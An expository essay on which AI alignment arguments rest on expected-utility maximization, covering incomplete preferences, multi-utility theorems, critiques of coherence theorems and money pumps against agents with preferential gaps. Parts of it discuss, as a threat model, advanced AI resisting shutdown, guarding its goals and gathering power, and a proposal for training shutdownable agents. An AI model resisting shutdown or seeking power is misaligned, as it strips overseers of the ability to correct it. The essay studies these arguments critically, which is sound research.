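# Which AI Alignment Results Depend on Expected-Utility Maximization, and What Changes for Agents with Incomplete Preferences

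## Expected utility and incomplete preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under risk. An agent that follows it assigns a number, called a utility, to every outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Economists developed the theory with consumers and gamblers in mind. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, borrowed it to model very capable AI. Some of the field's best-known worries rest on that model, namely that such a system would resist shutdown, guard its goals against change, and in some circumstances stop deferring to people.

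An agent can maximize expected utility only if, for any two options, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. People often seem to fail this condition, and an AI system might fail it too, by accident or by design. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to lack certain preferences so that they let people shut them down. Whether the familiar alignment worries apply to agents like these depends on the assumptions behind each worry, starting with expected-utility maximization.

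### The four axioms and the theorem

An agent chooses between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. An outcome that is certain to happen is a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1. The notation p ≿ q means that the agent weakly prefers p to q, that is, likes p at least as much as q. The agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≿ q holds and q ≿ p does not. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that gives p with probability α and r with probability 1 − α.

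In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) derives expected utility theory from four axioms. Authors word independence and continuity slightly differently; the versions below follow Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006).

- Completeness: for all lotteries p and q, p ≿ q or q ≿ p. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- Independence: p ≿ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1. Blending the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking alone.
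- Continuity: if the lotteries p₁, p₂, … converge to p, the lotteries q₁, q₂, … converge to q, and pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, then p ≿ q. Preferences do not jump in the limit.

Suppose an agent cares about saving a life absolutely more than about money, so that it prefers a one-in-n chance of saving the life to a sure $100, however large n gets. In the limit the chance is zero, and the agent prefers $100 to nothing. This reversal in the limit violates continuity.

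In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that made these conditions famous. For a finite set of outcomes, it comes to this: an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q ⇔ Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o),

where the sums run over the outcomes o. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

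An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, because real numbers are always comparable, their order is transitive, and expected utility is linear and continuous in the probabilities. Conversely, a utility function can be constructed from any preferences that satisfy the axioms. Let b be a best outcome and w a worst outcome, and compare an outcome o between them with the gamble that gives b with probability t and w otherwise. The agent prefers o when t is close to 0 and the gamble when t is close to 1. By completeness, it either has a preference or is indifferent at every t in between, and by continuity there is a t at which it is indifferent. Define the utility of o as that t. By independence, the agent is indifferent between a lottery and the same lottery with each outcome replaced by its equivalent gamble. The result is a single gamble between b and w, in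 which the probability of b is the original lottery's expected utility.

The construction relies on completeness to guarantee a crossover point. Gustafsson retells an example from the first systematic paper on the subject, Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. There need not be an exact probability of coffee at which the preference reverses. There may instead be a range of probabilities over which the person prefers neither, and then no single number can serve as the utility of cocoa.

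### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent can lack a strict preference between two options in two ways. It is indifferent, X ∼ Y, when X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold. It has a preferential gap, X ∥ Y, when neither holds. Completeness rules out preferential gaps but not indifference.

So far the difference is only notation. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps would change nothing of practical interest. The substantive difference is in how the lack of preference responds to a small improvement. A sweetening of an option is a slightly improved version that the agent prefers to the original. An agent that is indifferent between two options prefers any sweetening of either one to the other option, whereas an agent with a gap between them still lacks a preference after some sweetenings.

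The case philosophers cite most comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can become a clarinettist or a lawyer, and neither career seems better to her. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would have to beat the clarinet, and it doesn't seem to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage had already hinted at the same reasoning about preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce set out a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

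Suppose the person rates careers on two utility scales, one reflecting the tastes of a music lover and the other the tastes of someone drawn to the law. She prefers one option to another when it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one.

| Option | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, the clarinettist's career | 5 | 1 |
| Y, the lawyer's career | 1 | 5 |
| Y+, the lawyer's career with better pay | 2 | 6 |

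X scores higher than Y on the first scale and lower on the second, so she does not rank them. She does not rank X and Y+ either, because X scores 5 to Y+'s 2 on the first scale and 1 to its 6 on the second. But Y+ scores higher than Y on both scales, so she prefers Y+ to Y. Better pay makes the legal career more attractive to her, but she still does not rank it against the music career.

No single utility function can reproduce her preferences. As Thornley notes, it would need u(X) = u(Y), u(X) = u(Y+) and u(Y+) > u(Y), which cannot all be true. Merging the two scales into a weighted average doesn't help either. If the first scale gets weight w, then X scores 1 + 4w, Y scores 5 − 4w and Y+ scores 6 − 4w. X ties with Y only at w = 1/2 and with Y+ only at w = 5/8, so any choice of w settles at least one comparison that she leaves open.

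Improving one of the options enough can close this gap. If the legal career rises to (5,9), it matches the clarinet on the first scale and beats it on the second, so she prefers it. Thornley calls such gaps local and contrasts them with global gaps, which no improvement can close. The agents he wants to train would have global gaps between lives of different lengths.

The small-improvement test depends on transitivity. Suppose a coffee drinker likes her coffee sweet and can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar but not one. She has no preference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she prefers three to one. This is the same pattern as X, Y and Y+, with two lumps as X. Yet one could describe her as indifferent in the first two comparisons, with complete preferences that violate transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work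 out the exact rationality conditions under which such cases reveal incompleteness. They add that the cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the underlying relation is complete. Gustafsson avoids the difficulty by stipulating that a lack of preference counts as indifference if any worsening would break it.

### A set of utility functions

No single utility function can represent the preferences of the person choosing a career, but a set of two can. A multi-utility representation is a set of utility functions such that an agent prefers one option to another only if no function in the set ranks the first option lower and at least one ranks it higher.

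McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, report that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" that completeness was a suitable idealization, and that they sketched a utility with several components but did not develop it. The paper also quotes Aumann, who thought all the axioms implausible as descriptions of people but found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". His theory dropped completeness and kept the other assumptions. Aumann (1964) later reported that one of his theorems was false as originally stated, but that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order or if a stronger continuity assumption replaces the original one.

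The clean result came later. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, credit it to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). For a finite set of outcomes, a preference relation is reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself), transitive, independent and continuous if and only if there is a convex set U of utility functions such that

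p ≿ q ⇔ Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o) for every u in U.

If completeness is weakened to reflexivity, an agent must compare each lottery with itself but need not compare different lotteries. The preference relation is complete exactly when U can be chosen to contain a single utility function, which is the special case that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers.

"Convex" means that U contains every weighted average of its members, so in the career example U contains the averages for every w from 0 to 1. Adding these averages changes none of the agent's preferences, because any ranking that two scales share is also shared by their average. The gap is the disagreement between the functions with w below 5/8, which rank the better-paid legal career first, and those with w above 5/8, which rank the clarinet first.

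We can now measure the band from the coffee and tea example. If the best outcome scores (10,10) and the worst scores (0,0), a gamble with chance t of the best and otherwise the worst scores (10t, 10t). The person prefers X to the gamble up to t = 0.1 and prefers the gamble to X from t = 0.5 upwards. Between those values she has a gap. For Y+ the band runs from 0.2 to 0.6. She does not prefer Y+ to X, even though both ends of its band are higher. Putting error bars on an expected-utility maximizer's utilities is therefore not enough to describe an agent with gaps, and recovering its preferences requires the whole set of utility functions.

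Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, considers lotteries that each involve finitely many outcomes. He proves that the expected multi-utility theorem still holds when the set of possible outcomes is countably infinite, but can fail when the set is uncountable. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a version for some uncountable sets, under a stronger continuity requirement. The failures matter little for an agent that distinguishes only finitely many outcomes.

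The remaining axioms have consequences, one of which is contested. A case from the philosopher Caspar Hare can be built with the career numbers. Let X+ be a sweetened clarinet career with scores (6,2), and toss a fair coin. Ticket A gives X+ on heads and Y+ on tails. Ticket B gives Y on heads and X on tails. Ticket A averages (4,4) and ticket B (3,3), so every utility function in the set favours A, and independence and transitivity alone yield the same answer. But on heads the comparison is between X+ and Y, and on tails between Y+ and X, and she ranks neither pair. Hare says to take ticket A. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reject prospectism, the theory that goes with this advice, because it conflicts with Competitiveness, a weakened dominance principle that they think any decision theory for such agents must obey. Giving up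 completeness while keeping independence is therefore open to dispute, though most of the mathematical literature does so.

### Why a gap might be reasonable

Raz thinks that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He argues that for some goods, this is part of what it is to value them. In his view, someone who would put a price on a month away from their spouse lacks the attitude that companionship requires, which is different from setting the wrong price. Ruth Chang agrees that "better", "worse" and "equal" do not cover every case, but she does not conclude that the remaining cases are incomparable. She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared for creativity and are "on a par", a fourth relation that, like incomparability, can still hold after one option is slightly improved.

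Other philosophers deny that the careers are incommensurable. John Broome attributes the appearance of incommensurability to vagueness in words like "better", and others attribute it to our ignorance of the facts. These disputes are about how good the careers really are, so they bear on whether an agent ought to have gaps in its preferences. An agent can have such gaps either way, since even a person who is wrong about the worth of two careers may fail to prefer either.

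### Two meanings of "preference"

Whether an agent has gaps in its preferences also depends on what a preference is. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated it as something in the mind, grounding utility in an "immediate sensation of preference" (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*). Completeness then requires a clear feeling about every pair of options. Cailloux and Destercke make this testable by requiring that the attraction remain stable over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of presentation. By that standard, people's preferences are incomplete. In one study that Cailloux and Destercke report, subjects considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 subjects asked to choose, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 were asked instead for the figure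 that would make the programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12% of cases.

A defender of completeness can reply that people have a complete ranking but report it inaccurately. Cailloux and Destercke answer that the shifts are systematic, so random errors cannot explain them. But a settled ranking reported with a systematic bias would produce the same data, so the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from incomplete preferences.

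Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X in choices between the two, and it lacks a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically. For example, on Monday he picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, on Tuesday he picks at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and on Wednesday, when the pistachio is gone, he always takes the mint with chips over plain mint. By this definition, those choices show a preferential gap between pistachio and mint. He uses the word "preference" this way because what matters for shutdown is what the agent does, and he does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only behaviour.

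An agent can have a gap in its mental preferences even though its behaviour fits complete preferences. For example, an agent might feel no preference between the clarinet and either legal career, and settle every such case by the alphabetical order of the options' labels. It would always choose X over both Y and Y+, and it would choose Y+ over Y because it prefers Y+. An agent with utilities 3, 2 and 1 for X, Y+ and Y would behave in exactly the same way. The behavioural definition can also imply a gap where there is none. Taken literally, it classifies an agent as lacking a preference between two options if a glitch makes it pick the worse one once in ten thousand tries. Applying the definition to a real system therefore requires a threshold, which the definition does not supply.

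### Choosing without a full ranking

An expected-utility maximizer chooses an option that it likes at least as much as every alternative. An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no such option. If the person choosing a career is offered X and Y+, she doesn't like either one at least as much as the other. Such agents need a different rule, and two are common.

One choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences is Maximality, which permits an agent to choose any option unless it prefers another available option. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished this from optimization, which requires choosing an option at least as good as all the others. Suppose an agent prefers Y+ to Y but has no preference between X and either of them. Maximality lets it choose X or Y+ when all three are available, but not Y, because it prefers Y+. If only X and Y are available, it may choose either. Maximality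 doesn't specify how the agent picks among the permitted options. It could choose randomly, as Thornley's behavioural notion of lacking a preference requires, or alphabetically.

The other rule is to keep the status quo unless an alternative is preferable to it. An agent holding Y would trade it for Y+. Holding X, it would turn down both Y and Y+, and holding Y+, it would turn down X. Thornley traces versions of the rule to the economist Truman Bewley and, in the alignment debate, to John Wentworth, and objects that some choices have no obvious status quo. The rule also conflicts with the behavioural notion of a gap. An agent that follows it never chooses at random between what it holds and what it is offered. It always keeps X when offered Y, and Y when offered X, so an observer can detect its gap only by seeing its choices from both starting points.

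The rules give different results over sequences of choices. Maximality, applied one choice at a time, lets an agent swap Y+ for X and then X for Y, leaving it with something worse than it started with. This makes the agent vulnerable to money pumps, which are sequences of choices through which an agent ends up paying for, or losing, something it could have kept for free. The status quo rule blocks the first swap.

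### When a conclusion depends on completeness

Alignment arguments typically have the form of a theorem: if an agent's preferences satisfy completeness and some further conditions, then the agent will do C, where C might be resisting shutdown. An agent with preferential gaps does not satisfy the premises, so it cannot be a counterexample, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will do C or that it won't. If C is resisting shutdown, for instance, dropping completeness does not imply that the agent will comply. Bales and colleagues note something similar about orthodox decision theory, which offers no advice to agents with incomplete preferences. To show that a conclusion needs completeness, one must give an example of an agent with gaps that meets the other conditions and does not do C. To show that it holds without completeness, one must prove it from premises that agents with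 gaps can satisfy. If nobody has done either, the question is undecided. The claim that a rational agent maximizes the expected value of a single utility function needs completeness. The person choosing between the clarinet and the law shows this, because her preferences are transitive, independent and continuous, but no single utility function represents them.

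## What the coherence theorems assume and prove

If an agent can have gaps in its preferences, anyone who models advanced AI as an expected-utility maximizer needs a reason to think advanced AI won't have them. The usual reason is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants, and a capable enough agent won't do this. Alignment researchers call this the coherence argument.

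### The coherence argument

In papers on self-improving AI from 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro sought to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts then made the idea familiar in alignment. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) describes someone whose preferences between cities run in a circle, so they keep paying for taxis that take them back to where they started. Avoiding this waste requires a consistent order of preference, but that order can rank Berkeley either above or below San Francisco. Yudkowsky calls this one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems" that lead to the same core requirements.

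The argument comes to this:

1. By the coherence theorems, an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its preferences fit expected-utility maximization. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy in some respect it cares about, and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently advanced artificial agents will fit expected-utility maximization.

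Writers often argue from this that such agents will resist shutdown, preserve their goals, and gather power and resources.

The argument is still in use. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey published in September 2026 to recruit mathematicians to the field, Levine (2026) gives the "coherence theorems" as one reason to expect agents to maximize expected utility. He states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as his example, then argues that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle, so competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing something. Levine lists completeness among the axioms and says only that competition "may" have this effect, but the only exploitable inconsistency he describes is a cycle. The person choosing between the clarinet and the law has no cycle in her preferences, so selection against cycles would not change them.

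### What each theorem assumes

In *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thornley examined the results that authors cite for premise 1 and concluded that none of them proves it.

Completeness is one of the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and dominated strategies don't appear anywhere in it.

Savage derived both a probability function and a utility function from an agent's preferences between acts, instead of taking probabilities as given. Each act leads to some outcome in every possible state of the world, and the agent maximizes expected utility under the two derived functions. Savage's first axiom requires the agent to rank all acts, so his theorem also assumes completeness.

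Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's theorem concerns an agent that ranks propositions, such as "I become a lawyer", by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. If the ranking is complete and meets certain other conditions, there are probabilities and desirabilities that reproduce it. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities.

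Dutch book results are about credences, which are degrees of belief. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather. In general, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent if and only if the agent's credences break the laws of probability. A companion result covers agents that learn from evidence by any rule other than conditionalization, the standard one. Neither result constrains preferences between things other than bets, such as careers or cities. Even for bets, the results assume something similar to completeness, because the agent must have a single price at which it would either buy or sell each ticket. Suppose an agent buys rain tickets below 40 cents, sells them above 60 cents and refuses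 to trade in between. Every trade it accepts is favourable if the chance of rain is 50%, so nobody can guarantee a profit from it, yet it has no single credence in rain.

Richard Cox's theorem also concerns belief and does not involve preferences. Cox assigned a real number to each degree of belief, which makes any two beliefs comparable. He showed that if these numbers satisfy certain consistency conditions, they are equivalent to probabilities.

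The complete class theorem comes closest to premise 1. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions given observations, and one policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. Suppose three policies score (5,1), (1,5) and (2,2), where the first number is the utility if it rains and the second the utility if it stays dry. Tossing a coin between the first two gives an average of 3 in either weather, so it dominates the third. No probability of rain makes the third policy best, because if the probability is w, the first two have expected utilities of 1 + 4w and 5 − 4w, and at least one of these is always 3 or more. The theorem does connect domination with expected utility, but assigning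 the scores requires assuming that the agent already ranks every result on a single scale, so completeness is again a premise.

None of these results proves that preferences are complete. Omohundro tried to assume less, but according to Thornley he overlooked completeness. He argued that an agent without vulnerabilities has no preference cycles, then treated an order without cycles as if it ranked everything. The career preferences are a counterexample, since they contain no cycle but leave the clarinet unranked. Thornley adds that Omohundro also ignored continuity and described his argument about risk as a simpler variant of a 1987 paper by Green, who assumes every axiom except independence.

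Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. These arguments depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses over time, so Thornley does not count their conclusions as theorems. The arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails.

### Replies to Thornley

Some readers thought the dispute was only about the meaning of "coherence theorem". One commenter wrote that of course the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is a coherence theorem, since it shows that anyone whose preferences have four intuitive properties can be represented as a utility maximizer. By Thornley's reasoning, the commenter said, Arrow's impossibility theorem would not really be about voting. (Arrow proved that no method of combining ranked ballots can meet a short list of fairness conditions when there are three or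 more options.) Thornley replied that he had defined "coherence theorem" in his second sentence.

The commenter has a point about the word, and another reader's suggested title, "You don't need to maximise utility to avoid domination", would have caused less trouble. But premise 1 still fails under the broader definition. To apply Arrow's theorem to a voting system, someone has to check that the system meets Arrow's conditions. In the same way, to apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to a future AI, someone has to show that the AI's preferences will be complete, because the theorem assumes completeness.

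Another reply relies on the complete class theorem. If an agent has complete and transitive preferences but cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. But this result applies only to agents that already have complete preferences, so it cannot show that capable agents will have them.

The reply is stronger than this suggests, because the same geometry applies to agents with gaps. The pairs of numbers can be read as scores on the career chooser's two scales instead of scores in two kinds of weather. If no alternative or mixture of alternatives beats a choice on these scales, that choice maximizes some weighted average of them. So each of her choices, taken alone, looks like the choice of an expected-utility maximizer, but the weights can differ between choices. She might take the clarinet over the better-paid legal career, which requires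 a weight of at least 5/8 on the first scale, and on another occasion take the ordinary legal career over the clarinet, which requires a weight of at most 1/2. Both choices are consistent with her preferences, but no single weighting fits both.

Inconsistent weights can leave her worse off on both dimensions. Suppose she makes these two choices for two pupils and cares about the total. She gets (5,1) + (1,5) = (6,6). If she had picked the better-paid legal career for one pupil and the clarinet for the other, she would have got (2,6) + (5,1) = (7,7). If she sees both choices coming, she can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans, which doesn't require ranking the clarinet against the law. An agent that decides one case at a time may not avoid it. The risk of domination therefore gives an agent with gaps in its preferences a reason to plan ahead, but it does not force the agent to close those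 gaps.

A third group of readers asked whether gaps matter if nobody can observe them. Thornley recommends that agents with gaps avoid exploitation by never choosing an option they disprefer to one they have already turned down. A commenter asked whether an agent following this policy would ever appear to violate completeness to someone who saw only its decisions. Thornley conceded that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences can interpret any behaviour as expected-utility maximization. But an observer who knows that the agent likes money and cares about which goods it ends up with can detect a gap. Suppose the agent picks A over B and later accepts a trade of A for B, which shows that it strictly prefers neither. The observer can then apply the small-improvement test by offering A plus a dollar in exchange for B. If the agent refuses, it has a gap, even though it has followed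 the recommended policy throughout.

An agent that follows the policy rules out more and more options as it goes along, which changes what an observer could see. Thornley agreed that its choices would look like those of an agent with complete preferences once it had turned down a wide enough array of options, but added that this might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, the gaps in its preferences visibly affect what it does. The reply that such an agent looks complete would therefore succeed only if the agent's past refusals already covered the choices that people worry about.

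### Deriving completeness from other principles

Some results rule out gaps without assuming completeness, and one way to do this is through continuity. Thornley and many others replace the limit version of continuity with an Archimedean one, under which an agent that prefers P to Z and Z to R also prefers some gamble between P and R to Z, provided that P is likely enough. The two versions are equivalent for complete preferences that satisfy independence. But if an agent with gaps has at least one strict preference and satisfies transitivity and independence, it can satisfy either version but not both. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, credits results of this kind to Dubra (2011) and to Karni and Safra (2015).

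The career chooser shows how the Archimedean version fails. Suppose she prefers a post that scores (2,5) to a teaching job that scores (2,2), and the teaching job to one that scores (1,1). Adding a one-in-a-million chance of the (1,1) job to the (2,5) post lowers its score on the first scale to just below 2, so she no longer prefers it to teaching. This sensitivity to tiny risks may be odd, but she doesn't lose anything by it.

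Lederman's own argument uses a principle he calls Negative Dominance: an agent prefers lottery f to lottery g only if it prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. For agents with complete preferences, this reduces to a dominance principle that nobody disputes. Lederman applies it to a consumer who holds some apples and oranges, where (4,−2) means gaining four apples and giving up two oranges. She prefers (1,1) to no change, but she has a gap between no change and (4,−2), and another between no change and (−2,4). Suppose she is offered a coin toss between those two trades. By Negative Dominance, she does not prefer the toss to no change, because she prefers neither trade to no change. Yet the toss brings one apple and one orange on average, so it seems that she should want it.

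Lederman derives the same conflict from independence, without the averaging. His derivation assumes that the consumer prefers more of either fruit and is neutral about risk when the quantity of only one fruit varies.

1. A coin toss between gaining and losing four apples is as good to her as no change, and so is a toss between gaining and losing four oranges. By independence, a lottery that gives (4,0), (−4,0), (0,4) and (0,−4) a quarter chance each is also as good as no change.
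2. Improve (−4,0) to (−4,4), and (0,−4) to (4,−4). By independence, she strictly prefers the improved lottery to no change.
3. Half of the improved lottery is a toss between (0,4) and (−4,4). Only the apples vary, so this half is worth (−2,4) to her. The other half is a toss between (4,0) and (4,−4), which is worth (4,−2).
4. So she strictly prefers a toss between (−2,4) and (4,−2) to no change, which Negative Dominance forbids.

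Lederman also proves versions in which the agent may be averse to risk, and in which she has preferences about lopsided trades. The argument requires preference gaps both for trades of oranges into apples and for trades of apples into oranges. An agent with such gaps must violate independence or Negative Dominance. Lederman explores giving up independence, and proves that a consistent theory can keep both the gaps and Negative Dominance.

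The agents with a set of utility functions, described in the previous section, satisfy independence but violate Negative Dominance. For example, the career chooser prefers a coin toss between clarinet at (5,1) and law at (1,5), which averages (3,3), to the teaching job at (2,2), even though she does not prefer either career to teaching.

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, replaces independence with a principle about people. Under this principle, called Personal Good, a lottery is better overall if it improves some people's prospects, leaves everyone else's equally good and changes nobody's chance of existing. The paper is about which outcomes are better, not what an agent prefers, but the structure of its argument also applies to preferences. Suppose a clarinettist's life X and a lawyer's life Y are incomparable,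 and let X+ be a slightly better version of X. A fair coin decides what happens to Ann and Ben.

| | Lottery 1, heads | Lottery 1, tails | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | X | Y | X+ | Y |
| Ben | Y | X | X | Y |

Ann and Ben always end up with different careers in Lottery 1 and with the same career in Lottery 2. Tarsney and colleagues assume that two outcomes are incomparable if they differ only in that one person gets X in one and Y in the other. They also assume that some small enough improvement or worsening preserves incomparability, and they take Ann's improvement from X to X+ to be small enough. Every outcome of Lottery 2 is therefore incomparable with every outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 is not better. But by Personal Good Lottery 2 is better, because Ben has the same chances in both lotteries and Ann's even chance of X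 has become an even chance of X+. So if all the assumptions hold, X and Y cannot be incomparable.

They extend the argument from individuals to groups of people, which rules out many other ways outcomes might be incomparable. They also show that, given further premises, a complete ranking of outcomes implies a complete ranking of lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. These premises include transitivity and Stochastic Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

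Negative Dominance is weaker than a related principle that compares lotteries state by state. Under the stronger principle, Hare's ticket A is not better than ticket B if it gives a better prize on neither heads nor tails. This conflicts with Stochastic Dominance, which ranks ticket A higher because it offers the same chances of better prizes. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson side with Stochastic Dominance in a closely related dispute. Negative Dominance is consistent with Stochastic Dominance because ticket A can yield X+, which is better than X, a possible prize of ticket B. As Tarsney and colleagues observe, people who accept the state-by-state principle, such as Bales and his co-authors, must also accept Negative Dominance.

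Defenders of incomparability can still reject Negative Dominance, which Tarsney and colleagues think is the most natural response, especially for those who see incomparability as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. They also give a reason to doubt the combination of Personal Good and Negative Dominance, even if all outcomes are comparable. They describe a lottery with infinitely many possible outcomes and ever larger populations. Everyone who might exist has a two-in-three chance of a good life, given that they exist, but bad lives outnumber good ones by one in every possible outcome. Swapping the good and bad lives makes everyone's prospects worse and every outcome better. If value is total welfare, Personal Good implies that the original lottery is better than the swapped one, and Negative Dominance implies that it is not, so at least one of the principles must have exceptions.

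An agent that breaks these principles doesn't seem to waste anything by doing so, which is what the coherence argument would need. The career chooser who takes the coin toss over the teaching job becomes a clarinettist or a lawyer, and she does not prefer teaching to either. The dominance argument may be a reason to think that value is complete, but it doesn't give a designer or competitor a way to profit from an AI with incomplete preferences. So the conclusion that capable agents will maximize expected utility over outcomes still needs completeness as a separate assumption.

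### Utility functions over whole histories

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, has a different objection, which would apply even if all agents had complete preferences. Any agent perfectly maximizes a utility function that awards a point for each step at which the agent does what it would do given the history so far. A robot that only twitches is an expected-utility maximizer in this sense, and so is an AI that always switches itself off when asked. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any observed history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

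The trick also works on agents with incomplete preferences. Anyone who uses the coherence argument therefore has to specify what the utility function is about. If it may be about whole histories, including the agent's own actions, the conclusion is true of every agent and doesn't predict resistance to shutdown or anything else. If it is about something narrower, such as the state the world ends up in, the conclusion has content, but one has to explain why an AI would care only about that and why it would be able to rank all such states.

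Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's construction does not refute her claim, because a force is weaker than a logical implication. An agent that already cares about outcomes and wastes resources through inconsistency has a reason to become more consistent. But that reason applies only to cycles and other sources of loss, and an agent can eliminate all of those and still have gaps in its preferences.

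Training may be a better reason than the coherence theorems to expect utility maximizers. Levine notes that reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training AI agents, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward, and any two numbers are comparable. He also warns that a trained agent often does not adopt the reward as its own goal, especially when it moves to a new environment. Theorems therefore can't settle whether training produces complete preferences, because the answer depends on the particular system.

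Premise 2, that advanced AI will avoid dominated strategies, has received less attention. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the whole argument, which he reconstructs as the claim that an agent must act as if it maximized expected utility in order to avoid exploitation. He argues that it fails, although he thinks the way it fails is instructive about how to model advanced systems. Part of the difficulty is that an agent whose preferences would let a trader take its money loses nothing until it meets that trader. Removing the vulnerability also takes resources, and Levine points out that exact expected-utility maximization would require unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power may do better to tolerate an inconsistency that rarely leads to a loss than to spend resources on removing it.

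## Whether incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable

The coherence theorems do not settle whether an agent with incomplete preferences will lose things it could have kept. Finding out requires working through particular sequences of choices.

### Two swaps and a loss

The person choosing a career has an offer for the better-paid legal career, Y+, which scores (2,6) on her two scales. A trader will offer her up to two trades, and she knows about both from the start.

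1. She may swap Y+ for the clarinettist's career X, which scores (5,1). If she refuses, she keeps Y+ and the trader leaves.
2. If she made the first swap, she may swap X for the ordinary legal career Y, which scores (1,5). If she refuses, she keeps X.

She has no preference between Y+ and X, so she can swap Y+ for X without acting against her preferences. She also has no preference between X and Y, so she can then swap X for Y. But she prefers Y+ to Y, and she could have kept Y+ by doing nothing. This is the single-sweetening money pump. Gustafsson, who traces it to Ruth Chang, calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump because he starts from the better option and worsens it.

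In the classic money pump, the agent wants every swap she makes. In Gustafsson's retelling of an example from 1955, a candidate prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. She starts with the contract for the full professorship and pays the dean $20 to swap it for the assistant post, another $20 to move to the associate post, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less. The career chooser did not prefer either of her swaps to refusing, so refusing would have fitted her preferences just as well. Gustafsson calls a pump non-forcing if the agent could rationally have refused to continue at some point.

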